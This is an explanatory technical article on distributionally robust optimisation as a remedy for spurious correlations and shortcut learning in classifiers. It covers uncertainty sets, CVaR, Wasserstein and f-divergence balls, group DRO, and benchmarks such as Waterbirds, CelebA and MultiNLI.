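# Distributionally robust optimisation: training on the worst case instead of the average to avoid spurious correlations

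## Average loss, shortcuts and the worst-case alternative

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method of choosing a model, or more generally a decision, that performs as well as possible under the worst of a set of probability distributions. Ordinary machine learning minimises the average error on the training examples, whereas DRO minimises the largest average error under any distribution in the set. The method comes from statistics and operations research. Machine-learning researchers have adopted it as a remedy for spurious correlations, which are associations between a feature and a label that hold in the training data but may not hold where people use the model.

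### Two training objectives

A classifier maps an input $x$, such as a photograph, to a label $y$, such as the name of an animal. Its parameters, written $\theta$, are the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function $\ell(\theta; x, y)$ measures how badly the model does on one example. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Cross-entropy, the usual choice for neural networks, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the right label. The training distribution $P$ describes how often each kind of example occurs in the source of the training data.

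Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard procedure, looks for the parameters with the smallest expected loss under $P$:

$$\theta_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(\theta; x, y)]$$

Nobody knows $P$ exactly, so in practice the expectation becomes the plain average over the training examples. DRO replaces the single distribution $P$ with a set $\mathcal{Q}$, the uncertainty set, and minimises the largest expected loss found in it. Write $R_Q(\theta)$ for the model's expected loss on examples drawn from a distribution $Q$. ERM then minimises $R_P(\theta)$, and DRO looks for

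$$\theta_{\text{DRO}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; R_Q(\theta)$$

The supremum is the maximum, or the least upper bound if no distribution in the set attains a maximum. For each candidate $\theta$, the inner problem finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which that model does worst, which can differ between models, and the outer problem picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $P$, the two objectives are the same, and enlarging the set never lowers a given model's worst-case loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, use the set to represent the test distributions on which the model should do well.

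We look beyond $P$ because of distribution shift, a difference between the distribution that supplied the training data and the one the model is used on. A model with a low average loss on the first can do badly on the second. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) measured this effect with photographs from camera traps, the motion- or heat-triggered cameras that biologists leave in the wild. They trained an image classifier on photographs from ten locations in the American Southwest. It mislabelled 19.06% of animal pictures taken on other days at the same locations, and 41.04% at nine new locations in the same region. Cropping each picture to the animal reduced these errors to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the error at new locations was still more than double. The overall mix of species was similar at old and new locations, so it probably does not explain the gap.

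### Where the worst-case idea comes from

The statistician Abraham Wald proposed ranking decisions by their worst outcomes, in work that began in 1939 and culminated in his book *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). The rule is called maximin when the outcomes are payoffs and minimax when they are losses.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces DRO to two earlier approaches in operations research. In 1955 Beale and Dantzig independently introduced stochastic programming, which minimises the expected loss under one known distribution and supplies the theory behind ERM. Its weakness is that the best decision for a slightly wrong distribution can be a bad one for the right distribution. Soyster's robust optimisation (1973), which was neglected until the late 1990s, dropped probabilities and minimised the loss at the worst parameter value in a set.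 It treats every value in the set alike, however unlikely, and can therefore be too cautious to be useful. DRO combines the two approaches by minimising the expected loss under the worst distribution in a set.

Herbert Scarf posed the first problem of this kind in 1958, about a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) describes how Scarf found the distribution with that mean and variance that made the vendor's costs highest, then chose the order quantity that minimised those highest costs. But many very different distributions share a mean and variance, and a vendor with years of sales records could rule most of them out. So in the 2010s researchers turned to sets of distributions close to the observed data. Operations researchers usually call $\mathcal{Q}$ an ambiguity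 set, but "uncertainty set" is more common in machine learning.

The use of DRO against shortcuts rests on the idea that a misleading feature will fail on at least one distribution in a well-chosen set. This idea is not part of the earlier history, which did not concern spurious correlations. Scarf's vendor did not know the demand, but had no misleading feature to avoid.

### Shortcut features and causal features

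*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual illustration, a classifier trained on photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The trained network does well, but it fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Beery and colleagues found a similar failure when they ran photographs of cows through a commercial recognition service. The service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for an animal in an Alpine pasture, but for one on a beach its five most confident labels included water and seashore and no animal.

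The landscape here is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label only through a spurious correlation. The animal's shape is the causal feature. In the mathematical theory, a causal feature is a direct cause of the label, but in image tasks researchers use the term more loosely for the object that the label describes. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. That is a judgement about how the world may change, and a single pooled dataset does not contain it.

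For this reason a conventional test set does not reveal a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. During training the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way, but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned to classify by position. It could have used any of three rules (shape, position or the number of white pixels), and a test with the original arrangement could not have shown which one it had learned.

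The same failure occurs in medical imaging, where more is at stake. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, which let it predict pneumonia reasonably well from each hospital's rate of the disease. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation and test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, so average accuracy stays high through model selection and drops only after deployment.

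### A thousand bird photographs

Suppose a dataset holds 1,000 photographs of birds, half waterbirds and half landbirds, and 95% of each kind appear against the expected background. Each combination of bird and background forms a group. A classifier could use a background rule, which labels the bird a waterbird if it detects water and a landbird if it detects land. It could instead use a shape rule, which relies on the bird's shape and is right 90% of the time, whatever the background.

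| Group | Photographs | Background rule correct | Shape rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on water | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Waterbirds on land | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| Landbirds on land | 475 | 100% | 90% |
| Landbirds on water | 25 | 0% | 90% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 95% | 90% |
| Worst group | | 0% | 90% |

The background rule has a higher average accuracy than the shape rule, 95% compared with 90%. But its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where a model does worst, is 0%, compared with 90% for the shape rule.

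The average comes out this way because it is a weighted sum. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the data and the model's expected loss on it is $R_g(\theta)$, then the average loss is

$$R(\theta) = \sum_g p_g \, R_g(\theta)$$

The background rule gets every example wrong in the two small groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, so its zero-one loss on each is 1, the maximum. Each group has a weight of 0.025, so together they add 0.05 to the average loss. The shape rule makes mistakes at a modest rate in every group, and its average loss is 0.10. The background rule's average loss falls as the small groups become rarer, and it stays below the shape rule's as long as they make up less than a tenth of the data. More photographs from the same source would not help, because the groups would appear in the same proportions.

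A learner that combined the two cues would do no better on the exceptions. Among the photographs with a land background that the shape rule labels "waterbird", on average 22.5 are waterbirds (90% of 25) and 47.5 are landbirds (10% of 475), so the best guess is still "landbird". Whenever the cues conflict, the learner with the fewest errors on this dataset follows the background, so it makes the same decisions as the background rule.

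Sagawa and colleagues built a real dataset with this pattern, called Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of their photographs and pasting them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. A standard image network trained with ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images but 60.0% on its worst group. The network had evidently learned something about birds, or its worst-group accuracy would be near zero.

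### When the reliable feature is available and the network ignores it

In the bird example, the shape rule is less accurate on the data, so ERM selects the other rule. If the shape rule were 100% accurate, its average loss would be 0, compared with 0.05 for the other rule. Even then, networks often learn the easier feature, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) used artificial data with 50 input coordinates to show that networks can rely on a simple feature and ignore more predictive complex ones. A single threshold on one coordinate predicted the label with 95% accuracy. Each of the others predicted it perfectly, but only for a model that could follow seven alternating bands of positive and negative examples. The networks scored about 95% on test data. When the researchers shuffled the simple coordinate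 to break its link to the label, accuracy fell to 50%, the level of chance, which showed that the networks were not using the perfect features. The same kinds of network reached 100% once the researchers removed the simple coordinate from the training set, so lack of capacity or data cannot explain the result.

Such an extreme result may be partly due to the artificial data. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) found in experiments that complex features keep some of their predictive power, and that simple features decide the prediction only for the subgroups that appeared with them in training. The 60% on Waterbirds is more consistent with this milder effect.

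The cause of the bias is less settled. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, studied linear classifiers on tasks easy enough that they should succeed, and traced the failures to a geometric and a statistical skew that spurious correlations create in the data. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) summarises this line of theory as a preference for large margins, meaning a wide gap between the decision boundary and the nearest examples. Shah and colleagues observed something close to the reverse in nonlinear networks, which relied on the simple feature and got a small margin when using every feature would have given a large one.

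A more recent account treats learning as data compression. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a learner picks the predictor $p$ with the smallest total description length,

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where $L(p)$ is the number of bits it takes to describe the predictor, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the number of extra bits per label that the predictor costs compared with the best possible one. With few examples the first term dominates and the simple shortcut wins. The complex feature takes over once

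$$N > \frac{L(p_{\text{shape}}) - L(p_{\text{background}})}{D(p_{\text{background}}) - D(p_{\text{shape}})}$$

If a shape model took 2,000 more bits to describe and saved a tenth of a bit per label, the total saving would match the extra description length after 20,000 examples. Marty and colleagues found that networks trained on coloured handwritten digits changed features as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that more data may not solve the problem. Where the surroundings carry real information about the label under $P$, a large enough dataset saves more bits than it takes to describe them too, and the learner moves from the causal feature to a predictor that uses all the informative features, including the surroundings.

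### Which distributions are in the set?

DRO has a different objective from ERM, so it can select a different rule, but whether it does depends on $\mathcal{Q}$. Suppose the uncertainty set for the bird photographs contains every distribution in which exceptions (waterbirds on land and landbirds on water) make up at most a share $c$ of the pictures, with each group otherwise unchanged. The background rule's loss is highest, at $c$, when exceptions are most common. The shape rule's loss is 0.10 under every distribution in the set. If $c$ is 0.08, the background rule has the lower worst-case loss, so DRO selects it, as ERM did. If $c$ is 0.5, the background rule's worst-case loss rises to 0.50 and DRO selects the shape rule.

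A set can also be too large. Suppose $\mathcal{Q}$ contains every reweighting of the 1,000 individual photographs. The worst distribution for the background rule puts all its weight on the 50 exceptions, and the worst for the shape rule puts all its weight on the pictures it mislabels. Both rules then have a worst-case loss of 1, so this loss no longer distinguishes a rule that fails on a recognisable kind of picture from one that makes scattered mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues raise the same worry about very general sets, which can yield overly pessimistic models fitted to implausible distributions.

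Even a well-chosen set $\mathcal{Q}$ can lead to more errors in use. If the birds still appear on their usual backgrounds 95% of the time, the shape rule makes twice as many errors as the rule it replaced. Choosing the shape rule makes sense only if one thinks the proportions may change and can say roughly how. In DRO, $\mathcal{Q}$ expresses this knowledge as a neighbourhood of the training data, mixtures of known groups, or interventions for which theorems connect the worst case to causal features.

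## Choosing an uncertainty set around the training data

The simplest uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$ is a ball containing every distribution within a chosen radius of the training distribution $P$, under some measure of distance between distributions. One can build it without knowing what the shortcut is. Researchers often imagine an adversary who picks the worst distribution in the ball, and the adversary's options depend on the distance measure.

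### Reweighting the examples

An f-divergence compares how probable each example is under two distributions. Let $r(x,y) = q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ be the ratio of the densities of $Q$ and $P$, and let $f$ be a convex function with $f(1) = 0$. The divergence is

$$D_f(Q \,\|\, P) = \mathbb{E}_P\,[f(r(x,y))]$$

Choosing $f(r) = r \log r$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and $f(r) = (r-1)^2$ gives the Pearson divergence. $Q$ must assign zero probability to anything that has zero probability under $P$.

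Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, write the worst case over a ball of radius $\delta$ as a problem of choosing weights:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta) = \sup_{r \ge 0} \; \mathbb{E}_P\,[r(x,y)\,\ell(\theta; x, y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_P[f(r)] \le \delta, \;\; \mathbb{E}_P[r] = 1$$

On a training set, $r$ becomes one weight per example. The adversary raises the weights of examples with high losses and lowers the rest, but it cannot add new examples. If a KL penalty replaces the fixed radius, the worst-case weight of example $i$ is proportional to $e^{\beta \ell_i}$, where $\beta$ sets the adversary's strength. With $\beta = 1$, an example with a loss of 3 gets about 7.4 times the weight of one with a loss of 1. *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning using Hardness Weighted Sampling* (Fidon, Ourselin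 and Vercauteren, 2020) connects this formula to hard example mining, the practice of training more often on examples that the model gets wrong.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, is the simplest case. Here the only limit is a cap on each weight. For $n$ examples and a fraction $\alpha$,

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta) = \max_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \, \ell_i(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le w_i \le \frac{1}{\alpha n}, \;\; \sum_i w_i = 1$$

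The adversary gives the largest permitted weight to the highest losses until the weight runs out, so CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples. With 1,000 examples and $\alpha = 0.1$, it is the mean of the 100 largest losses. CVaR is appealing because it is an upper bound on the average loss of every subset containing at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, including subsets nobody has identified.

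### Moving the examples

The Wasserstein distance is the least cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability. Write $z$ for an example $(x,y)$, $c(z,z')$ for the cost of moving it to $z'$, and $\pi(z,z')$ for the amount of probability that a plan $\pi$ moves from $z$ to $z'$. If the data can take only finitely many values, the distance is

$$W_c(P,Q) = \min_{\pi} \sum_{z} \sum_{z'} \pi(z,z')\, c(z,z')$$

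where the minimum runs over every plan that turns $P$ into $Q$. For continuous data an integral replaces the sums. A ball under this distance can include pictures that nobody collected. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) shows that the worst-case distribution, in cases where one is guaranteed to exist, consists of separate points near the training examples. Kuhn and colleagues review later results showing that $N+1$ points are enough for $N$ examples. The adversary therefore works mainly by moving examples, where an f-divergence would only let it reweight them.

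A duality theorem turns the search over distributions into a separate search for each example:

$$\sup_{Q:\, W_c(Q,P) \le \rho} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; z)] = \inf_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda \rho + \mathbb{E}_P\Big[ \sup_{z'} \big( \ell(\theta; z') - \lambda\, c(z,z') \big) \Big] \Big\}$$

The adversary moves each example to the point that maximises its loss minus $\lambda$ times the cost of the move. For neural networks, researchers usually fix $\lambda$ and search for that point by gradient ascent on the input, a procedure that Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi introduced. Researchers often make the cost of changing a label infinite, so the adversary can alter a picture of a waterbird but not its label.

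### What the radius does

With a very small radius, DRO acts as a regulariser, discouraging overfitting. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) proves that, as the radius shrinks, the Wasserstein objective approaches the ordinary training loss plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. This penalty favours models whose loss changes little when an example moves slightly. For a Pearson ball of moderate radius, the worst-case loss is the mean loss plus $\sqrt{\delta}$ times the standard deviation of the losses.

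Much of the theory sets the radius to cover sampling error, the difference between a finite dataset and the distribution that produced it. In the standard theory, a Wasserstein ball contains the true distribution with high probability if its radius is of order $n^{-1/\max\{2,d\}}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the dimension of the data. Ignoring constants, 10,000 examples give a radius of 0.01 in two dimensions and 0.91 in a hundred. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) notes that these formulas can be pessimistic in high dimensions and suggests setting the radius from the data, for example by cross-validation. *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) shows that a radius of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ is enough if the robust loss only has to bound the true loss, up to a small remainder.

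All these radii shrink to zero as the dataset grows. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, conclude that this kind of DRO guards against overfitting and not against a substantial shift. The failure of a shortcut is a shift of that second sort, since collecting more data from the same source does not remove it. Li and colleagues bound the excess loss on a target distribution $P_T$ for a radius that stays fixed:

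$$\text{excess loss} \;\le\; L \cdot \inf_{Q:\, W(Q,P) \le \rho} W(Q, P_T) \;+\; C_2(\rho) \;+\; C_n$$

Here $L$ limits how fast the loss can change as an example moves, and $C_n$ does not depend on the radius. The first term measures how far the target lies outside the ball, so it shrinks as the radius grows. The penalty $C_2(\rho)$ grows with the radius because training also covers distributions that will never occur.

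This second effect can dominate. In *Stable Adversarial Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2020) built a regression problem in which a stable input $S$ determined the target $Y$, apart from noise, and an unstable input $V$ was a noisy multiple of $Y$. The multiple was 1 for 180 training points and −0.1 for the other 20, and ranged from −2 to 2 in the tests. ERM relied heavily on $V$. As the researchers raised the radius of a Wasserstein ball from 0 to 20, the coefficients of both $S$ and $V$ shrank. The error varied less between test environments, but on average it was much higher than ERM's.

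The ball has this effect because it measures changes in all inputs in the same way. In a linear model, the loss is sensitive to each input in proportion to its coefficient, so the adversary penalises reliance on the useful input as well as the misleading one. A similar problem arises with photographs of birds, where the background usually fills more of the frame than the bird. If the cost counts changed pixels, a budget large enough to replace the water with land is also large enough to replace the bird. Because the label stays fixed, the uncertainty set then includes pictures of landbirds labelled "waterbird".

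### Why the shortcut still wins

Balls based on an f-divergence have a more basic problem, which Hu and colleagues set out in three theorems. Theorem 1 concerns the zero-one loss. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < 1$, then

$$R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) < R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_2) \iff R(\theta_1) < R(\theta_2)$$

so the worst-case error ranks classifiers exactly as the average error does. If $R_{\text{adv}}(\theta_1) = 1$, every classifier with the same or a higher average error also has a worst-case error of 1.

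The proof uses the fact that the zero-one loss has only two values. Suppose the adversary gives different weights to different mistakes. Replacing those weights with their average leaves the expected loss unchanged and, because $f$ is convex, does not increase the divergence. The same holds for the correct predictions. The adversary therefore needs only one weight $r_1$ for all mistakes and one weight $r_0$ for everything else. For a classifier with error rate $e$, it maximises $e\,r_1$ subject to

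$$(1-e)\,f(r_0) + e\,f(r_1) \le \delta, \qquad (1-e)\,r_0 + e\,r_1 = 1$$

The maximum in this problem depends only on the error rate $e$, not on which examples the classifier gets wrong. Hu and colleagues show that the maximum rises with $e$ until it reaches 1.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, prove the corresponding result for CVaR, where the worst-case error has a simple formula:

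$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \min\{1,\; e/\alpha\}$$

The bird example shows the consequence. The background rule has an average error of 0.05 and the shape rule 0.10.

| Fraction $\alpha$ | CVaR of the background rule | CVaR of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shape rule does no better than the background rule at any value of $\alpha$. At 0.1, the worst hundred photographs for the background rule are its 50 mistakes and 50 correct answers, whereas the shape rule makes enough scattered mistakes to fill all hundred places. At 0.05, the adversary can put all its weight on mistakes under either rule, so the two rules tie.

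Networks minimise a surrogate loss such as cross-entropy because the zero-one loss gives no useful gradient. Theorem 2 covers the common surrogates when the model can represent any function and the training distribution is known exactly. Under these assumptions, minimising the worst-case surrogate loss leads to the same predictions as the Bayes classifier, which gives each input its most probable label under $P$, at least on the inputs to which the adversary gives weight. ERM has the same target. If the two cues in the bird example are the model's only inputs, the Bayes classifier predicts from the background whenever they conflict. If each photograph fully determines its label, the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes and need not use the shortcut, but the theorem still gives DRO no advantage over ERM in finding that classifier.

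Theorem 3 applies to finite datasets and to limited models, including neural networks, with a single output score $\hat{y}$. Any stationary point of f-divergence DRO, meaning a point where its gradient vanishes, is also a stationary point of ERM with a steeper loss, which satisfies

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{steep}}}{\partial \hat{y}} = h(\ell)\, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \hat{y}}$$

for some non-negative, non-decreasing function $h$. Examples with high losses pull harder on the parameters, as they do when one replaces the logistic loss with the exponential loss. Under a mild condition, which always holds for the KL divergence, a convex surrogate of the usual kind gives a steeper loss that still aims at the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution.

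With cross-entropy as the loss, the shape rule in the bird example still does not get a lower CVaR than the background rule. Suppose each rule attaches one confidence to all its predictions, and training picks the confidence that minimises CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.2$, mistakes make up a quarter of the worst fifth of examples for the background rule and half of it for the shape rule. The best confidences are 75% and 50%, with CVaRs of 0.56 and 0.69, so the background rule again has the lower CVaR. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the best confidence is 50% for both rules, so the model gives waterbird and landbird equal probability for every picture. Liu and colleagues describe this outcome as a symptom of an uncertainty set that is too large.

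The theorems do not settle every case. In regression, people usually train and test with the same continuous loss, so a steeper loss can make the model more robust by that measure. Hu and colleagues warn, however, that it also makes the model very sensitive to outliers. For a classifier from a limited class, Theorem 1 still fixes the ranking by worst-case error, but training on a steeper surrogate can move the decision boundary. Whether this helps depends on whether the high-loss examples are exceptions to the shortcut or just noisy.

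The result also doesn't apply to classifiers that choose at random between several models. Zhai and colleagues give the example of five models, each 90% accurate, whose mistakes never overlap. A random choice between them has an expected error of at most 0.2 on any example, so its CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is 0.2, compared with 1 for any single model. Choosing at random would not help if all five models relied on the same shortcut, such as the background, because they would make the same mistakes. Using another measure of tail loss is also unlikely to help, because *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (Holland, 2024) extends the result to quantiles, exponentially tilted losses and many other criteria.

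### Experiments without group information

Hu and colleagues compared linear classifiers trained with DRO and ERM on eight datasets, using a KL ball with $\delta = 0.5$ for DRO. They measured the average error and the error after an unfavourable shift in the mix of classes, and repeated the comparison for subclasses on four of the datasets. DRO had a higher average error than ERM in all twelve comparisons, and a higher error after the shift in nine. Hu and colleagues suggest that DRO's sensitivity to outliers may explain its poor results.

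*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) reports more mixed results on five tabular benchmarks for methods that do not receive the true group labels. Averaged over the benchmarks, worst-group accuracy was 44.7% for a standard network, 45.6% for CVaR, 47.8% for a ball based on the chi-squared (Pearson) divergence and 43.2% for a KL ball. All three robust methods lost two to three points of mean accuracy. XGBoost, an ordinary method based on decision trees, reached 46.0% worst-group accuracy with no robust training. Reweighting can therefore change what a model learns, but the gains were small and depended on the divergence.

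The three theorems do not cover Wasserstein balls, which performed badly in an experiment on income prediction. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (Konti, Shen and colleagues, 2025) used the Adult dataset, which records whether each of 47,621 people earns more than \$50,000 a year. The researchers formed six groups by combining three race categories with the two income labels. White people with lower incomes made up about 64% of the data, and Black people with higher incomes about 1%. The training data had equal numbers of people at every level of education, while the test data kept the original distribution. The researchers trained a small neural network in ten independent trials.

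| Method | Average of the six group accuracies | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| Standard DRO (Wasserstein) | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| Group DRO | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Group DRO with a Wasserstein ball around each group | 0.71 | 0.61 |

Standard DRO did worse than ERM, and its worst-group accuracy stayed near zero at every penalty strength the researchers tried. Konti and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty set, a single ball around the pooled data, which lets large groups dominate the objective. Group DRO instead minimises the loss on the worst group.

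The design limits what can be concluded about shortcuts from this result. Under standard DRO, the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.97, and the average over the groups was close to one half. A model that predicted a low income for nearly everyone would produce these figures, because three of the six groups consist of people with low incomes. The failure may therefore be due more to a rare label than to a misleading feature. Group DRO also had an advantage because its groups were defined partly by the income label, which identified in advance where the failures would be.

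### Restricting what the adversary can change

*Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) argues for building the set from the shifts expected in the task instead of using an abstract ball. Hu and colleagues do this by tying the weights, so that those of all examples in a known category rise or fall by the same factor. In the bird example, with a Pearson ball of $\delta = 0.5$ and a separate weight for each photograph, the worst-case error is 0.20 for the background rule and 0.31 for the shape rule. If the photographs in each group of bird and background share a weight, the background rule's error stays at 0.20, but the shape rule's falls to 0.10 because the adversary can no longer put extra weight on its scattered mistakes alone. In experiments, tying the weights by class or subclass gave a lower error than ERM after the shift in eleven of the twelve comparisons.

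Restricting the uncertainty set helps only if it still includes a shift that makes the shortcut fail. *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation* (2020) allows only the label proportions to change, and reduces the error under adversarial label shifts on the ImageNet photographs by more than 2.5 percentage points. The same set would not help in the bird example, because changing the share of waterbirds leaves 5% of each kind on the wrong background, so the background rule's error stays at 5%.

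Another approach lets the distribution of inputs change but fixes the probability of each label given the input. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) takes the CVaR of the expected loss at each input, whereas ordinary CVaR uses the loss on each example. The paper's example fits a line through the origin to data in which 15% of the points lie to the left of zero and follow a different slope, while the other 85% have very noisy labels. An ordinary CVaR adversary mostly selects noisy points on the right, but the restricted adversary selects the group on the left, because noise averages out of the expected loss.

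This keeps the model from fitting noise, but a shortcut may fail in a way that the set excludes. Suppose the model in the bird example sees only the background and the bird's shape, and training pictures with a land background and a waterbird's shape are labelled "landbird" more often than "waterbird". If the adversary cannot change that probability, the model still does best by following the background, however common such pictures become. Duchi and colleagues acknowledge that holding these probabilities fixed may be too optimistic where unmeasured causes differ between groups, and they extend their method to allow limited changes.

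Liu and colleagues keep the Wasserstein ball but change its shape. Their cost function multiplies the change in each feature by a weight of at least 1. Changing a feature with a high weight uses more of the adversary's budget, so the adversary mostly changes the others. They choose the weights using data from several environments, aiming for a model with a low average loss and a small gap between the highest and lowest environment losses. In the regression problem with $S$ and $V$, this shrank the coefficient of the unstable input and left the stable one almost unchanged.

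The method was less successful on images. Liu and colleagues coloured handwritten digits red or green so that colour predicted the label during training, then reversed the link in the test. They also flipped a random 20% of the labels, so a model that recognised every digit would score about 80%, while guessing would score 50%. ERM scored 8.5%, the ordinary Wasserstein ball 48% and the reshaped ball 57%. With the ordinary ball, the model largely stopped relying on colour but did not learn to recognise the digits. The reshaped ball, which needed data from two environments, closed only part of the gap to 80%.

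## Building the uncertainty set from groups

Group DRO lets the adversary change only the proportions of groups that the researcher has named in advance. Sagawa and colleagues treat the training distribution as a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1, \dots, P_m$. Their uncertainty set contains every mixture of the same groups:

$$\mathcal{Q} = \Big\{ \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g P_g \;:\; q_g \ge 0, \; \sum_{g=1}^{m} q_g = 1 \Big\}$$

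Each training example needs a group label. New examples do not, because the finished model predicts from the input alone.

### Why the worst case is always one group

The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, and a weighted average cannot exceed its largest term:

$$\sum_{g} q_g R_g(\theta) \;\le\; \max_{g} R_g(\theta)$$

The two sides are equal when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. Geometrically, the possible weights form a simplex (a triangle for three groups, a tetrahedron for four), and each corner puts all the weight on one group. The weighted loss is linear in the weights, so it is largest at a corner. Finding the worst of infinitely many mixtures therefore only requires comparing the $m$ group losses, and group DRO minimises the largest, $\max_g R_g(\theta)$.

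The training proportions no longer appear in this objective, so a group of 25 photographs counts as much as a group of 475. The uncertainty set also doesn't require choosing a radius. It includes distributions further from the training data than a small ball does, but allows variation in fewer directions. With four groups, the adversary can choose three weights freely, compared with 999 if it reweighted 1,000 photographs individually.

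*Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2021) also uses a milder version that caps each group's weight at $1/\alpha$ times its share of the training data. This is CVaR applied to groups instead of examples. With $\alpha = 0.2$ in the bird example, the two groups of exceptions can grow from 5% to at most 25% of the pictures, so the background rule's worst-case error is 0.25, still well above the shape rule's 0.10.

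### How the groups make a shortcut costly

To target a known shortcut, researchers form one group for each pair of label and shortcut value. The uncertainty set then includes mixtures of these groups in which the correlation is absent or reversed. If the four bird groups have equal weight, the background carries no information about the bird. If most of the pictures are exceptions, waterbirds appear mostly on land.

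A model that uses only the background cannot do well on all of these mixtures. Suppose it labels a fraction $a$ of the pictures with water as "waterbird". On these pictures, its error is $1-a$ for waterbirds and $a$ for landbirds. The two errors add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more. The model's worst-group accuracy therefore cannot exceed 50%, however strong the correlation in the training data.

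The shape rule is the best choice for this set if the model has only the two cues. When the four groups have equal weight, the background is useless, so no model can have an average error below the shape rule's 0.10. A model's worst-group error is at least as high as its average error, so it can't be below 0.10 either, and the shape rule achieves this minimum because its error is 0.10 in every group. This argument requires the shape cue to be equally reliable in all four groups. If birds were harder to make out against trees than against water, the best model might still use the background to some extent.

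### Three standard datasets

Much of the research on group DRO uses three datasets that Sagawa and colleagues divided into groups in this way.

| Dataset | Label | Shortcut | Groups | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 4 | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Blond or dark hair | Gender | 4 | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
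| MultiNLI | Entailment, contradiction or neutral | Negation words | 6 | 206,175 | 1,521 entailments with negation |

In each dataset the smallest group is about 1% of the training data. Waterbirds is artificial, so the researchers know every background. They counted seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds, and took the backgrounds from photographs of oceans, lakes and two kinds of forest. In the validation and test sets, each kind of bird appears equally often on land and on water, so there are enough pictures of the rare groups to measure accuracy on them.

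The labels still contain mistakes. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, note that three species listed as waterbirds are landbirds. Correcting these labels raised the worst-group accuracy of group DRO from 90.6% to 94.1%, a larger difference than the gap between many competing methods.

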